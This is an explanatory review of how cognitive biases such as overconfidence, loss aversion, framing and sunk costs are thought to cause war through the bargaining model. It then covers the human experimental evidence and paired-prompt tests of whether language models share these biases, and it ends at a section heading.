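# Do language models share the cognitive biases that behavioral theories blame for war?

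## How cognitive biases are said to cause war

Behavioral international relations is the field that explains leaders' decisions by the psychology of human judgment, drawing mainly on research into cognitive biases. A cognitive bias is a tendency for judgments or choices to depart in a predictable direction from a stated standard, such as consistency or expected value (the average payoff of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability). For example, most people overrate their own abilities, and most feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Scholars in the field argue that when a head of government or a general staff makes such errors, a dispute that diplomacy could have settled can become a war.

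Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same biases. The consequences would depend on how a bias is thought to lead to war. In the best-developed account, which is based on bargaining, a bias causes a war when it stops two sides from reaching a settlement that both would have preferred to fighting.

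### The bargaining range

Wars are costly, but they recur. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Leaders might be irrational, or they might enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs. Fearon asked instead how leaders who count the costs correctly could still end up fighting. Psychological explanations also have to start from his bargaining model, because it shows what a bias would have to do to cause a war.

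Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100, such as territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 10. War is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A should therefore accept any share above 50, and B should accept any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than fighting, and these divisions are called the bargaining range.

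In general, let V be the value of the prize, p the probability that A wins, and c_A and c_B the two sides' costs. The range runs from pV − c_A to pV + c_B, so its width is the total cost of the war, here 20. The odds affect where the range lies but not whether it exists. If A's chance of winning were 90 percent, A would get more, between 80 and 100, but the two sides would have just as much reason to settle.

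Fearon needed three assumptions for this result. First, both sides know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they are unsure what it is. Second, the prize is divisible, or one side can compensate the other with money or with concessions elsewhere. Third, neither side likes gambling, so each would take half the prize over a coin toss for all or nothing. He thought none of these assumptions especially strong. A leader who violated the third would resemble a compulsive gambler, and Fearon doubted that many such leaders had existed, though he thought Hitler might have been one.

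Even when there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, rational leaders can fail to reach one. Each side may have private information about its strength and a reason to bluff about it, or one side may be unable to commit to honoring the deal later. Fearon regarded these as the two serious rationalist explanations. The psychological explanations challenge his assumptions instead. Overconfident leaders misjudge the odds, and leaders who face a loss may prefer to gamble.

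### Mutual optimism

Suppose that A and B disagree about who would win. A puts its own chance of victory at a, B puts its own chance at b, and each acts on its own figure. A will take no less than aV − c_A. B insists on keeping at least bV − c_B, so the most it will yield is V − bV + c_B. No division satisfies both sides when A's minimum is larger than B's maximum:

aV − c_A > V − bV + c_B

Rearranged, the condition is

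a + b − 1 > (c_A + c_B) / V

The left side is the amount by which the two estimates together exceed 100 percent, and the right side is the total cost of the war as a fraction of the prize.

If A puts its chance of winning at 75 percent and B puts its own at 60 percent, with costs still at 10 each, A will accept no less than 65 and B will give up no more than 50. No deal is possible because the two estimates exceed 100 percent by 35 points, which is more than the combined costs of 20 percent of the prize. In Fearon's more extreme example, two states dispute $100, war costs each of them $20, and each is certain it will win, so each demands at least $80.

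Mutual optimism, in which the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, does not always rule out a deal. If war would cost each side 10 percent of the prize's value, and A puts its chance at 70 percent while B puts its own at 45, A wants at least 60 percent of the prize and B will yield up to 65, so they can still agree. If the estimates are 85 and 40 percent, A wants at least 75 percent and B will yield no more than 70, so no deal satisfies both even though B expects to lose. The less war would cost and the more valuable the prize, the less optimism it takes to rule out a deal.

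The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whose work made the idea famous, attributed such inconsistent estimates to moods that have no ground in fact. Fearon added two other sources. Military questions are complicated enough that analysts with the same evidence can reach different answers, and each government knows things about its own forces that the other does not. Under a strict definition of rationality, only this private knowledge is a rational cause of disagreement, because two fully rational parties with identical information should arrive at the same odds.

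Political scientists dispute whether optimism among rational sides can cause war at all. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), argued that in an important class of situations it cannot, because each side should treat the other's willingness to fight as evidence that it has overrated its own chances, and reconsider. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), replied that the models behind this conclusion let one side impose peace on an opponent who strictly prefers war. They showed that in the standard bargaining model, war breaks out if and only if both sides are optimistic. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (2016), answered that this result followed from how Slantchev and Tarar defined optimism, which was as exactly the level of belief at which a side starts to make risky offers. They showed that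 once both sides have even a little private information, war no longer occurs exactly when both are optimistic. Mutual optimism was not both necessary and sufficient for war under any definition they tried, and some wars in their model began with both sides almost completely pessimistic.

Much of this debate concerns rational actors, but it also bears on biased ones. Fey and Ramsay's argument depends on each side learning from the other's readiness to fight. Slantchev and Tarar point out that a leader whose confidence has no rational basis may not learn. He believes that he is stronger and that his opponent cannot see it, so the opponent's readiness to fight does not change his mind. A bias that resists correction therefore does more damage than an honest disagreement of the same size.

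Overconfidence can also cause a war when there are settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to another whose strength it does not know. Suppose the two are dividing a prize worth 100, war would lose each side 10, and the opponent has a 60 percent chance of winning if it is strong and 40 percent if it is weak. A strong opponent will then accept 50 or more, and a weak one 30 or more. The proposer can offer 50 and be sure of peace, or offer 30, which gains it 20 if the opponent is weak but leads to war if it is strong. The low offer is better on average if the chance of a strong opponent is below 50 percent. A proposer that believes this chance is 40 percent when it is really 60 will make the low offer and get a war six times in ten, although in each case both sides would have preferred some division of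 the prize.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

Misjudged odds are only one route to war. Two sides can agree exactly on the odds and still refuse every division because of how they value the outcomes. The standard account of such valuations is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In expected-utility theory, the older account of rational choice, a person compares final states, such as total wealth after the gamble. In prospect theory a person compares gains and losses from a reference point, often whatever he has now or feels entitled to. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, wrote the value of an outcome x as

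v(x) = x^α when x is zero or more

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β when x is below zero

Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ from the choices of 25 graduate students. Later estimates of λ tend to be somewhat lower. A meta-analysis of 607 estimates from 150 articles found a mean of 1.955, according to Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024).

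The formula contains two separate departures from expected value, which writers on war often treat as one. The first is loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses, measured by lambda. A lambda of 1 means no loss aversion, while a person with a lambda of about 2 turns down a coin toss that could lose $100 unless it could also win roughly $200. The second is risk-seeking in losses, a preference for a gamble over a sure loss of the same expected value. It comes partly from the exponent β. When β is below 1, each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before, so someone already facing a large loss has comparatively little to fear from a larger one.

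Kahneman and Renshon, in *Why Hawks Win* (2007), illustrate the taste for gambling with a choice between a sure loss of $890 and a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000. The gamble loses $10 more on average, but most people take it. Lambda does not affect this choice, because both options are losses and it multiplies both alike. The exponent of 0.88 makes the gamble just barely preferable. Most of the preference comes from people giving a probable outcome less weight, relative to a certain one, than its probability warrants, which is another element of prospect theory. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses, a 90 percent chance has a weight of only about 0.77, which makes the sure loss seem much worse than the gamble.

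Now return to A and B, with even odds and costs of 10 each. By expected value, war is worth 40 to each side and any share between 40 and 60 will do. But let each side regard the whole prize as rightfully its own. Any compromise is then a loss: a side that receives x has lost 100 − x. War is a loss too, of 10 if the side wins and of 110 if it is beaten. With probability weighting left out, the smallest share x that a side will accept satisfies

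λ(100 − x)^β = ½ × λ × 10^β + ½ × λ × 110^β

Lambda appears in every term and cancels, so the degree of loss aversion doesn't affect either side's demands, but the exponent does. At 0.88, each side's minimum rises from 40 to about 43, and deals between 43 and 57 remain possible. At 0.5, it rises to about 53, and no division satisfies both sides because their minimums add up to more than 100. Below an exponent of roughly 0.62, no deal is possible. Restoring probability weighting, with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, raises the minimum to about 48 at 0.88, the exponent they found, which leaves almost no acceptable deals.

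Loss aversion matters again when the two sides start from a different reference point, and it can then favor peace. If each side regards half of the prize as its own, an even split brings it no loss, while war threatens a loss of 60, magnified by lambda, against a possible gain of 40. The table gives the results for even odds and war costs of 10 for each side, with lambda at 2.25 and no probability weighting.

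| What each side regards as its own | Exponent | Smallest acceptable share | Deals both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference point (expected value) | 1 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| None of the prize | 0.88 | 26 | 26 to 74 |
| Half of the prize | 0.88 | 32 | 32 to 68 |
| The whole prize | 0.88 | 43 | 43 to 57 |
| The whole prize | 0.5 | 53 | none |

So the same psychology widens or narrows the range depending on what each side thinks it already owns. *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that combines Fearon's model with Tversky and Kahneman's value function, therefore treats the choice of reference point as critical and analyzes four types. Wording might matter in diplomacy for the same reason. A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options as gains or as losses. If a mediator persuaded both sides to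 see the territory as something to win rather than something to lose, the range in the table would widen from 14 points to 48, even though the facts about the war had not changed.

### Kahneman and Renshon's list

Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon made the broadest claim about bias and war. In a 2007 article in *Foreign Policy*, they reported that they had listed the biases found in forty years of psychological research and that every one favored hawks. *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) describes seven biases in detail. They use "hawkish" to mean a propensity for suspicion, hostility and aggression in a conflict, and for less trust and cooperation when the parties try to resolve it. They argue that if a leader heard advice from a hawk and a dove, the biases would make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be.

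Positive illusions are people's tendencies to overrate their own abilities, exaggerate their control over events, and expect better futures for themselves than for others like them. In a conflict, these tendencies produce the mutual optimism described above, and they cause deadlock in negotiations when both parties overrate their bargaining position. Kahneman and Renshon note that some studies found much less of this optimism in Japan than in Canada, and that a leader can also be too optimistic about the chances of a negotiated peace.

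The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and neglect their situation. A government that makes this error attributes its rival's arms purchases to aggressive intent and overlooks the possibility that its own provoked them. But when a distrusted rival makes a concession, the government concludes that circumstances forced the rival to make it. The government therefore treats hostile acts as confirming its suspicion but doesn't become less suspicious after friendly ones. In Fearon's model this would appear as a commitment problem, since no government signs a deal that it believes its rival intends to break.

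People also overestimate how visible their own intentions are, which psychologists call the illusion of transparency. A government that means no harm assumes that its rival can see this, so it does too little to reassure the rival. Kahneman and Renshon's example is the American advance toward the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, during the Korean War. Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, believed that the Chinese could not possibly doubt the peaceful intentions of the United Nations forces. But China had warned that it would intervene if forces other than South Korea's crossed the 38th parallel, and it then intervened with almost 800,000 troops.

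The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more highly once one owns it, and Kahneman and Renshon treat it together with loss aversion. It makes negotiators averse to concessions, because each side counts what it gives up as a loss and what it receives as a gain. For example, two states might each gain 1.5 units of security for every missile the other scraps and lose 1 unit for every missile they scrap themselves. Scrapping one missile each would leave both better off by half a unit. But if they weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the same exchange feels like 1.5 gained against 2.25 lost, and both refuse it. The effect does not extend to goods held only for trade, so territory seized as a bargaining chip should be easier to hand back.

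Compromise is particularly difficult over territory that has changed hands, because people adapt to gains almost at once and to losses slowly. The state that captured a province soon regards it as its own, while the state that lost it continues to do so. Each then sees any compromise as a loss, as in the two bottom rows of the table.

At that point, leaders facing losses become risk-seeking, which Kahneman and Renshon expect chiefly to prolong wars. The losing side can surrender and accept a sure loss, or fight on with a small chance of escape and a large chance of something worse. Risk-seeking tempts it to fight on. They cite the American dilemmas in Vietnam and Iraq as examples. They also note that wars can be prolonged for a reason unrelated to bias, because a leader who has brought his country close to defeat may suffer no more personally if the war goes on, even though his citizens will.

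Pseudo-certainty is the tendency to treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if a decision reaches a later stage. After the 1967 war Israel held the Sinai peninsula, which would clearly have helped it in another war with Egypt. Opponents of returning Sinai focused on that advantage and gave too little weight to the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that keeping Sinai meant a 30 percent chance of war and a 10 percent chance of losing that war, and that returning it meant a 5 percent chance of war and a 20 percent chance of losing. The overall risk of losing a war is then 3 percent if Israel keeps Sinai and 1 percent if Israel returns it. Someone who looks only at the war itself sees the risk of losing double from 10 to 20 percent. Israel agreed to return Sinai in the Camp David Accords of 1978, and Kahneman and Renshon take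 the decades of peace since then as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong.

The last item, reactive devaluation, is the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. In the first example above, A should accept any share over 50. If B offers 55 and A values it a tenth less because it comes from B, A treats the offer as worth 49.5 and rejects it. Because this reduction depends on who makes the offer, A might accept the same division if a third party proposed it.

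The list establishes less than the 2007 article implied, as Kahneman and Renshon later acknowledged. They describe the pattern as a chance observation for which they found no deep reason, and they don't claim it holds without exception. They concede that nobody can prove a bias was at fault in a particular decision, and they offer the seven biases as hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders actually believed. Most of the experiments they rely on did not involve conflict, so applying the results to leaders' decisions about war is largely an inference. They do cite one war game, published in 2006, in which players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. They also chose which biases to list, and a different selection might lean less heavily toward conflict. Loss aversion, for example, belongs on the list when both sides claim the whole prize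 or must trade concessions, but it favors peace when both are roughly content with what they have.

### Anchoring and sunk costs

Two other biases matter for bargaining, though neither has its own entry on Kahneman and Renshon's list. One is anchoring, in which an earlier, irrelevant number influences a later estimate or offer. People start from the number and usually don't adjust far enough away from it. Kahneman and Renshon mention anchoring only in a note, as one possible cause of the fundamental attribution error.

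Anchoring could block a settlement by distorting a side's estimate of its odds or its idea of acceptable terms. If A's planners start from an old staff paper's estimate of a 90 percent chance of victory, they may adjust for everything that has changed since and still stop at 75, when the evidence supports 60. If B rates its own chances at 60 percent, no deal will then be acceptable to both. Or A may have opened the talks by demanding 90 of the 100, a figure chosen to please a domestic audience. If that demand raises A's idea of a reasonable outcome to 75, A will refuse offers between 50 and 70 that would have served it better than war. Whether anchoring is hawkish depends on the anchor, though. A number within that range, such as the share each side got in an earlier treaty, could help the two converge on a deal.

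Sunk costs are costs that a party has already incurred and cannot recover. Escalation of commitment, also called the sunk-cost fallacy, means putting more into a failing course because of what has already been spent on it. Suppose that A and B have fought for a year and spent 30 each, that A's chance of winning is still 60 percent, and that finishing the war would cost each side another 10. The 30 is gone whatever they do next, so the range of settlements that both sides should prefer to more fighting is still 50 to 70 for A. But if each side feels that a settlement must also repay what it has spent, A will want at least 80 and B at least 60, out of a prize of 100. The talks will fail even if each side adds only a little over a third of its spending to its minimum. Every further month of fighting also increases the amount that each side wants back.

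Escalation of commitment requires that money, lives or prestige have already been lost, so it explains why wars continue better than why they start, though the cost of mobilizing an army could have the same effect in a crisis. Kahneman and Renshon see it as closely related to risk-seeking in losses, because stopping turns a possible loss into a certain one. Other psychologists attribute it to self-justification: the person who chose the course does not want to admit that it was a mistake. The tendency seems to be stronger in groups and when whoever made the original decision is still in charge, both of which are often true of governments at war.

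### Why language models might share these biases

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pretraining, developers run it over a vast body of mostly human-written text and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that the words that actually come next become more probable. In finetuning, they turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give its own answers. Developers train reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, on further problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. This strengthens the kinds of working that lead to correct results. Models could plausibly acquire human biases, because predicting human writing well requires reproducing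 how people estimate, choose and justify themselves, errors included, and because human raters may reward answers that share their own leanings. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, an article on nuclear decision-making, asserts that AI models built on human input often magnify human biases, but its example is sexist content, not misjudgment of the odds of war. Models may not acquire all of these biases, however. Their training text includes textbooks that describe the biases and explain the correct answers, and practice on checkable problems may teach a model to calculate expected values where a person would go by feeling. Some of the proposed causes, such as attachment to a possession or the wish to protect one's self-image, have no obvious counterpart in a program. Experimenters can still give a model the same gambles as a person and estimate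 lambda from its choices. On any given task, the model may err in the human direction, make no error, or err in the opposite direction.

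## What experiments on people show about bias and conflict

Historians can rarely show that a bias caused a particular war. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) illustrates why with a general who puts his chance of winning a battle at 70 percent and loses. The general may have misjudged the odds, or he may have judged them correctly and been unlucky. With many such judgments, one could check whether generals who say 70 percent win about seven battles in ten. But major conflicts are rare, officials seldom state their odds as numbers, and governments classify the most important estimates.

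Experiments avoid these difficulties. A researcher can give hundreds of people the same problem and change one feature, such as who made an offer, to see whether their choices change. But the participants are not deciding about a real war.

### Overconfidence in a war game

The experiment closest to the mutual-optimism argument is the 2006 war game that Kahneman and Renshon cited. *Overconfidence in Wargames*, by Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, describes the game, in which about 200 people each led an imaginary country in a dispute with a rival. Before play, they predicted how they would rank against the other players. Their average prediction was better than 100, roughly the average of 200 ranks, so the players were overconfident as a group. The more overconfident players were more likely to attack without provocation.

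Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often, and the link between overconfidence and attack was statistically significant only among men. Players with more testosterone expected to do better, but this did not hold within either sex, so the experiment could not separate any effect of testosterone from other differences between men and women.

The experimenters did not assign confidence at random, so some other trait, such as competitiveness, could have made the same players both boastful and aggressive. The result is consistent with overconfidence causing attacks but doesn't prove it.

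Overconfidence may also have benefits. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) used a computer simulation to examine a proposal from evolutionary biology that overconfidence raises ambition and resolve, helps to bluff opponents, and can bring a net benefit despite occasional failures. In the simulation, overconfident actors had advantages in war. A simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions, but the possibility fits the bargaining model, because a state could gain from overconfidence on average even if its wars left the two sides together worse off.

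### Do groups correct their members?

Cabinets and general staffs make most decisions about war, and critics of psychological explanations have argued that individual errors may cancel out when people deliberate. Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) by comparing groups with individuals in three large experiments. Each experiment examined one bias: reactive devaluation, risk-seeking in losses, or the intentionality bias, which is a readiness to see other people's actions as deliberate.

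Groups were as susceptible as individuals to all three biases. Neither having a hierarchy nor deciding as equals significantly reduced the size of the bias. Diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. These results do not prove that deliberation has no effect, but they are evidence against expecting a committee to reliably remove these errors, at least when its members all share them. Averaging judgments helps when people err in different directions, but a bias by definition leads them to err in the same direction.

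### How well officials judge the odds

Government officials might be less biased than the public, since they have experience and strong reasons to be accurate. Friedman surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials studying at four institutions for advanced military education. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In each survey, they read 30 to 40 statements about international affairs, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true.

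When the officials put the chance that a statement was true at 90 percent, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident. Friedman also gave each person a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better. The officials averaged 0.280, while someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.250. The officials did have some knowledge, because the statements they rated as likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its value. A group of 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys was about as overconfident.

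Earlier studies of professional forecasts had mixed results. Friedman notes that Mandel and Barnes found underconfidence in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, while Miller found that American estimates about nuclear proliferation were at first quite overconfident and later improved. Those forecasts were the finished work of intelligence services, while Friedman's officials were answering a survey. He regards their answers as intuitions, which are only one input to a decision. Careful procedures might still remove the bias, or even reverse it.

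Some of this overconfidence is easy to remove. Friedman had a random subset of the officials spend about two minutes reading an account of how overconfident their predecessors had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who had not read it (lower is better). This was a clear improvement, although they would still have done better by answering 50 percent every time.

Asking for numbers may also make people more overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, another set of experiments on national security professionals, found that overconfidence grew when they had to put their own estimates in figures, particularly among weaker forecasters. But numbers cannot be the whole cause, because when Friedman's officials used words instead, 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

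Friedman's most relevant result for mutual optimism comes from 280 questions that he wrote in two opposite versions. For example, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent, but across all the questions they added up to 110, because people tended to believe whichever version they were shown. If two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning a war also added up to 110 percent, they could still find a deal unless their combined losses from the war would be worth less than a tenth of what they were fighting over. Governments might be more optimistic than this about their own armies, since the officials had no stake in most of the questions.

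This finding also supports a common objection to Kahneman and Renshon, that doves make the same errors as hawks. One of Friedman's questions was about the chance that Russia and Ukraine would officially declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Overestimating that chance is a dovish mistake, and the same habit would lead someone to overestimate the chance of a threat. Kahneman and Renshon claim only that the biases favor hawks on balance, and the war game gives this some support. But calibration surveys alone can't show which side the biases favor overall, because that depends on which possibilities governments spend their time considering.

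### Elected politicians

Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and three colleagues gave decision problems to several hundred serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to several thousand citizens. In one problem, about sunk costs, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses, expecting to recover it all, but after five years it was short by either $50 million or $200 million. The department in charge wanted to extend the program with another $100 million and projected that this would recover both the new money and the whole shortfall. The *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* report that 84 percent of legislators voted for the extension, compared with 71 percent of citizens.

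In *This fallacy helps explain why Republicans have pursued such unpopular policies* (Good Authority, 2018), Sheffer and Loewen concluded that politicians are significantly more prone to the sunk-cost fallacy than ordinary citizens. They suggested this could help explain why governments escalate their commitment to armed conflicts in which they have suffered many casualties.

The experiment does not establish that past losses drove the votes. Anyone who believed the department's projection had a good reason to vote yes, because a further $100 million would bring in $150 million or $300 million. If past losses were driving the votes, a larger loss should have produced more support, but 86 percent of legislators backed the extension when the shortfall was small and 81 percent when it was large, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment also had no version without a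 shortfall for comparison. Legislators were more willing than citizens to continue a failing program, but that may be because they had more faith in official projections.

Escalating commitment to a failing policy is not always simply a mistake. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) found that observers judged people who escalated their commitment to be more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 percent more money. A leader who persists with a losing policy may be building a reputation for keeping his word, which could help him in the next negotiation.

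The evidence on framing is stronger. Some of the legislators answered a version of the "Asian disease" problem, a standard test in which people choose between two responses to an epidemic. In the classic version, 600 people are expected to die. Some participants are told that one program saves 200 people for certain, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Others are told that 400 people die for certain under the first program, while the second has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. The two descriptions differ only in wording, and the expected number of deaths is 400 for both programs.

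Forty-one percent of legislators chose the gamble when the wording was about gains, and 80 percent chose it when the wording was about losses. The figures for citizens were 36 and 71 percent, a shift of 35 points compared with 39 for legislators. The sample included only 29 Israeli legislators, and the shift among them was too small to distinguish from chance. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) repeated a modified version of the test with 440 local politicians in the United States and again found that the wording affected their choices.

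People in public office resemble the public in how they respond to framing and how well calibrated they are. Ordinary participants are therefore a reasonable benchmark for language models, even when the question is how a government would behave. But the legislators were choosing health programs and loans, and Friedman's officials were judging facts and making forecasts, so neither group had to decide whether to fight.

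### How loss-averse are people?

A human benchmark also requires knowing how large a bias is, and researchers disagree about this for loss aversion, the best-known one. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the average lambda of 1.955 given earlier. Because it includes so many estimates, the range of uncertainty is narrow, from 1.82 to 2.10. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a paper on language models, lists this average alongside much lower figures from two other analyses. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' data, using only gambles that had gains and losses of equal size and did not appear in a fixed order. They found 1.07, which is too close to 1 to count as significant loss aversion.

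The critics think that much of the apparent loss aversion comes from how experimenters build their lists of gambles. Suppose the possible gains on a list run up to $40 and the possible losses only up to $20. A $20 loss is then the worst on the list, while a $20 gain is middling, so people who judge each amount against the others will seem to fear losses more. Losses that grow steadily from one question to the next may also attract extra attention. And if turning down a gamble means leaving things as they are, some people will turn it down out of inertia.

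Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, tested this on an experiment by Mrkva and colleagues, who had defended loss aversion in a 2020 paper subtitled "Loss Aversion Has Moderators, But Reports of its Death are Greatly Exaggerated". Zeif and Yechiam also found loss aversion when they kept the original design, but it disappeared for small amounts when they presented gains and losses symmetrically and in random order, in five studies with 2,001 participants.

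Brown and colleagues recorded several features of each study's design and found that few made a substantial difference to the average. Defenders can cite this finding, but the 1.07 comes from the same data, which weakens their reply. They can also reasonably say that experiments with small sums provide little evidence about the large losses that matter in war. That still leaves the size of loss aversion at high stakes uncertain, since nobody can run an experiment in which people stand to lose provinces or armies.

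In the missile exchange from the previous section, each side would gain 1.5 units of security and give up 1. The table shows how the three estimates of lambda change that exchange, and how large a prize a person would need on a coin toss to risk losing $100. The table leaves out the other parts of prospect theory.

| Source of the estimate | Lambda | Win needed to offset a $100 loss | How the missile exchange feels |
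|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 1.96 | $196 | 1.5 gained, 1.96 lost: refuse |
| Walasek and colleagues | 1.31 | $131 | 1.5 gained, 1.31 lost: accept |
| Yechiam and Zeif | 1.07 | $107 | 1.5 gained, 1.07 lost: accept |

At either of the lower figures, loss aversion no longer blocks this deal. If lambda were 1.31, it could still block a deal with a narrower margin, such as giving up 1 unit to gain 1.2.

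Risk-seeking in losses has firmer support, though its size also varies. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025) summarized 812 estimates from 166 papers in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*. They found that the average pattern matched prospect theory, in which the exponent for losses is below 1. But *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) reports that the exponent was 1 or more in 24 percent of the estimates for losses. An exponent above 1 makes each further dollar of loss hurt more than the last, which discourages gambling. The same paper cites two studies that put the exponent for losses at 0.975. In the previous section's example, where two evenly matched sides each claim the whole prize, an exponent of 0.975 raises the smallest share each will accept only from 40 to about 41, if probability weighting is left out. Any strong taste for gambling would then have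 to come from how people weigh the odds.

### What a model would have to show

To count as reproducing a human bias, a language model should err in the same direction as people, and the experiment should rule out other reasons for its answer. In the loan problem, a model that voted to extend the program 84 percent of the time would match the legislators, but it might only be relying on the projection. An experimenter would need to present the same investment with no earlier loss and see whether the model voted for it less often.

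The model's error should also be similar in size to people's. A researcher can put a question to a model thousands of times, so even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. If rewording the disease problem moves a model's choices by 3 points, the model has a framing effect, but it is far smaller than the 35 points found among citizens. The comparison is fair only when people and models face the same task. A model with a lambda of 1.3 would look much less loss-averse than people when compared with Brown and colleagues' average, typical when compared with Walasek and colleagues' figure, and more loss-averse than people when compared with Yechiam and Zeif's.

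Finally, the bias should appear in conflict settings. A model might refuse a coin toss that could win $150 or lose $100 but accept the missile exchange, perhaps because it treats the first as a gamble and the second as an arms control problem. Its loss aversion would then not hinder a settlement.

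## Paired-prompt tests of many biases at once

A paired-prompt test includes the comparison that the legislators' loan problem lacked. The experimenter writes two versions of a scenario that differ only in a feature that should not affect the answer, such as an arbitrary number or a switch from "70 percent succeed" to "30 percent fail". The model answers each version separately on a fixed scale. If its answers shift consistently, the feature is influencing them. A computer can fill in the details of each scenario, so researchers can test dozens of biases.

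### The bias score

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores each pair as

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_C is the model's mean answer to the control version, and μ_T is its mean answer to the treatment version, which adds the irrelevant feature. The scale has n options, and k is set to 1 or −1 for each test so that a positive score means the model's answers shift in the same direction as people's.

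Suppose a model chooses what share of a budget to spend on advertising from 11 options, 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Its mean answer is option 5.0 (40 percent) in the control version and option 6.6 (56 percent) after the prompt mentions a high number. With k at 1, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16. A score of zero means the number had no effect, and a negative score means it pushed the answer the opposite way.

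A shift of this size could matter in bargaining. In the first section's example, A and B have a 60 and a 40 percent chance of winning, and war costs them a combined 20 percent of the prize. If a high anchor raised one side's estimate by 16 points, the two estimates would add up to 116 percent and a deal would still be possible. If high anchors raised both estimates by that much, they would add up to 132 percent and a deal would no longer be possible.

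### From GPT-3 to thirty biases

The first tests were small. Kraishan recounts that Binz and Schulz gave classic psychology problems to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found several human-like errors. In 2023, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Itzhak and colleagues, however, found that finetuning could add biases.

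Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built a much larger set of tests for *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). They ranked 188 biases by how often management research mentions them and chose 30 from near the top. They wrote a pair of templates for each bias, and GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 decisions by managers in 25 industries. This produced 30,000 tests, which they gave to 20 models for less than $800 in total. They checked 300 of the tests by hand and found three with flaws that could have affected the result.

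In the anchoring test, the treatment version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than some percentage, such as 87, and then asks for the allocation. In the framing test, the model evaluates something described by either a positive figure or the matching negative one. Unlike the Asian disease problem, this test does not involve choosing between a gamble and a sure thing. In the test for escalation of commitment, the model is told that a past decision now looks wrong and gives its likelihood of changing that decision. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. The test measures reluctance to abandon one's own choice, which is one proposed cause of escalation, but not the effect of money already spent.

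Malberg and colleagues found that most of the 30 biases went in the same direction as in humans. The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, while a program that chose its answers at random averaged about zero. Models differed widely on loss aversion, from about zero for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.73 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. Larger and more capable models were not consistently less biased.

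These scores can be compared with Kraishan's by direction but not by size, because the two studies use different formulas. Malberg and colleagues divide the difference between the two answers by the larger answer, and for some tests they first convert each answer to its distance from a reference point. If the anchor in the advertising example is 80 percent, which is option 9, the control answer is 4 options away from it and the treatment answer is 2.4 away. The difference of 1.6, divided by 4, gives a score of 0.40, whereas Kraishan's formula gives 0.16 for the same answers.

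### More reasoning did not reduce bias

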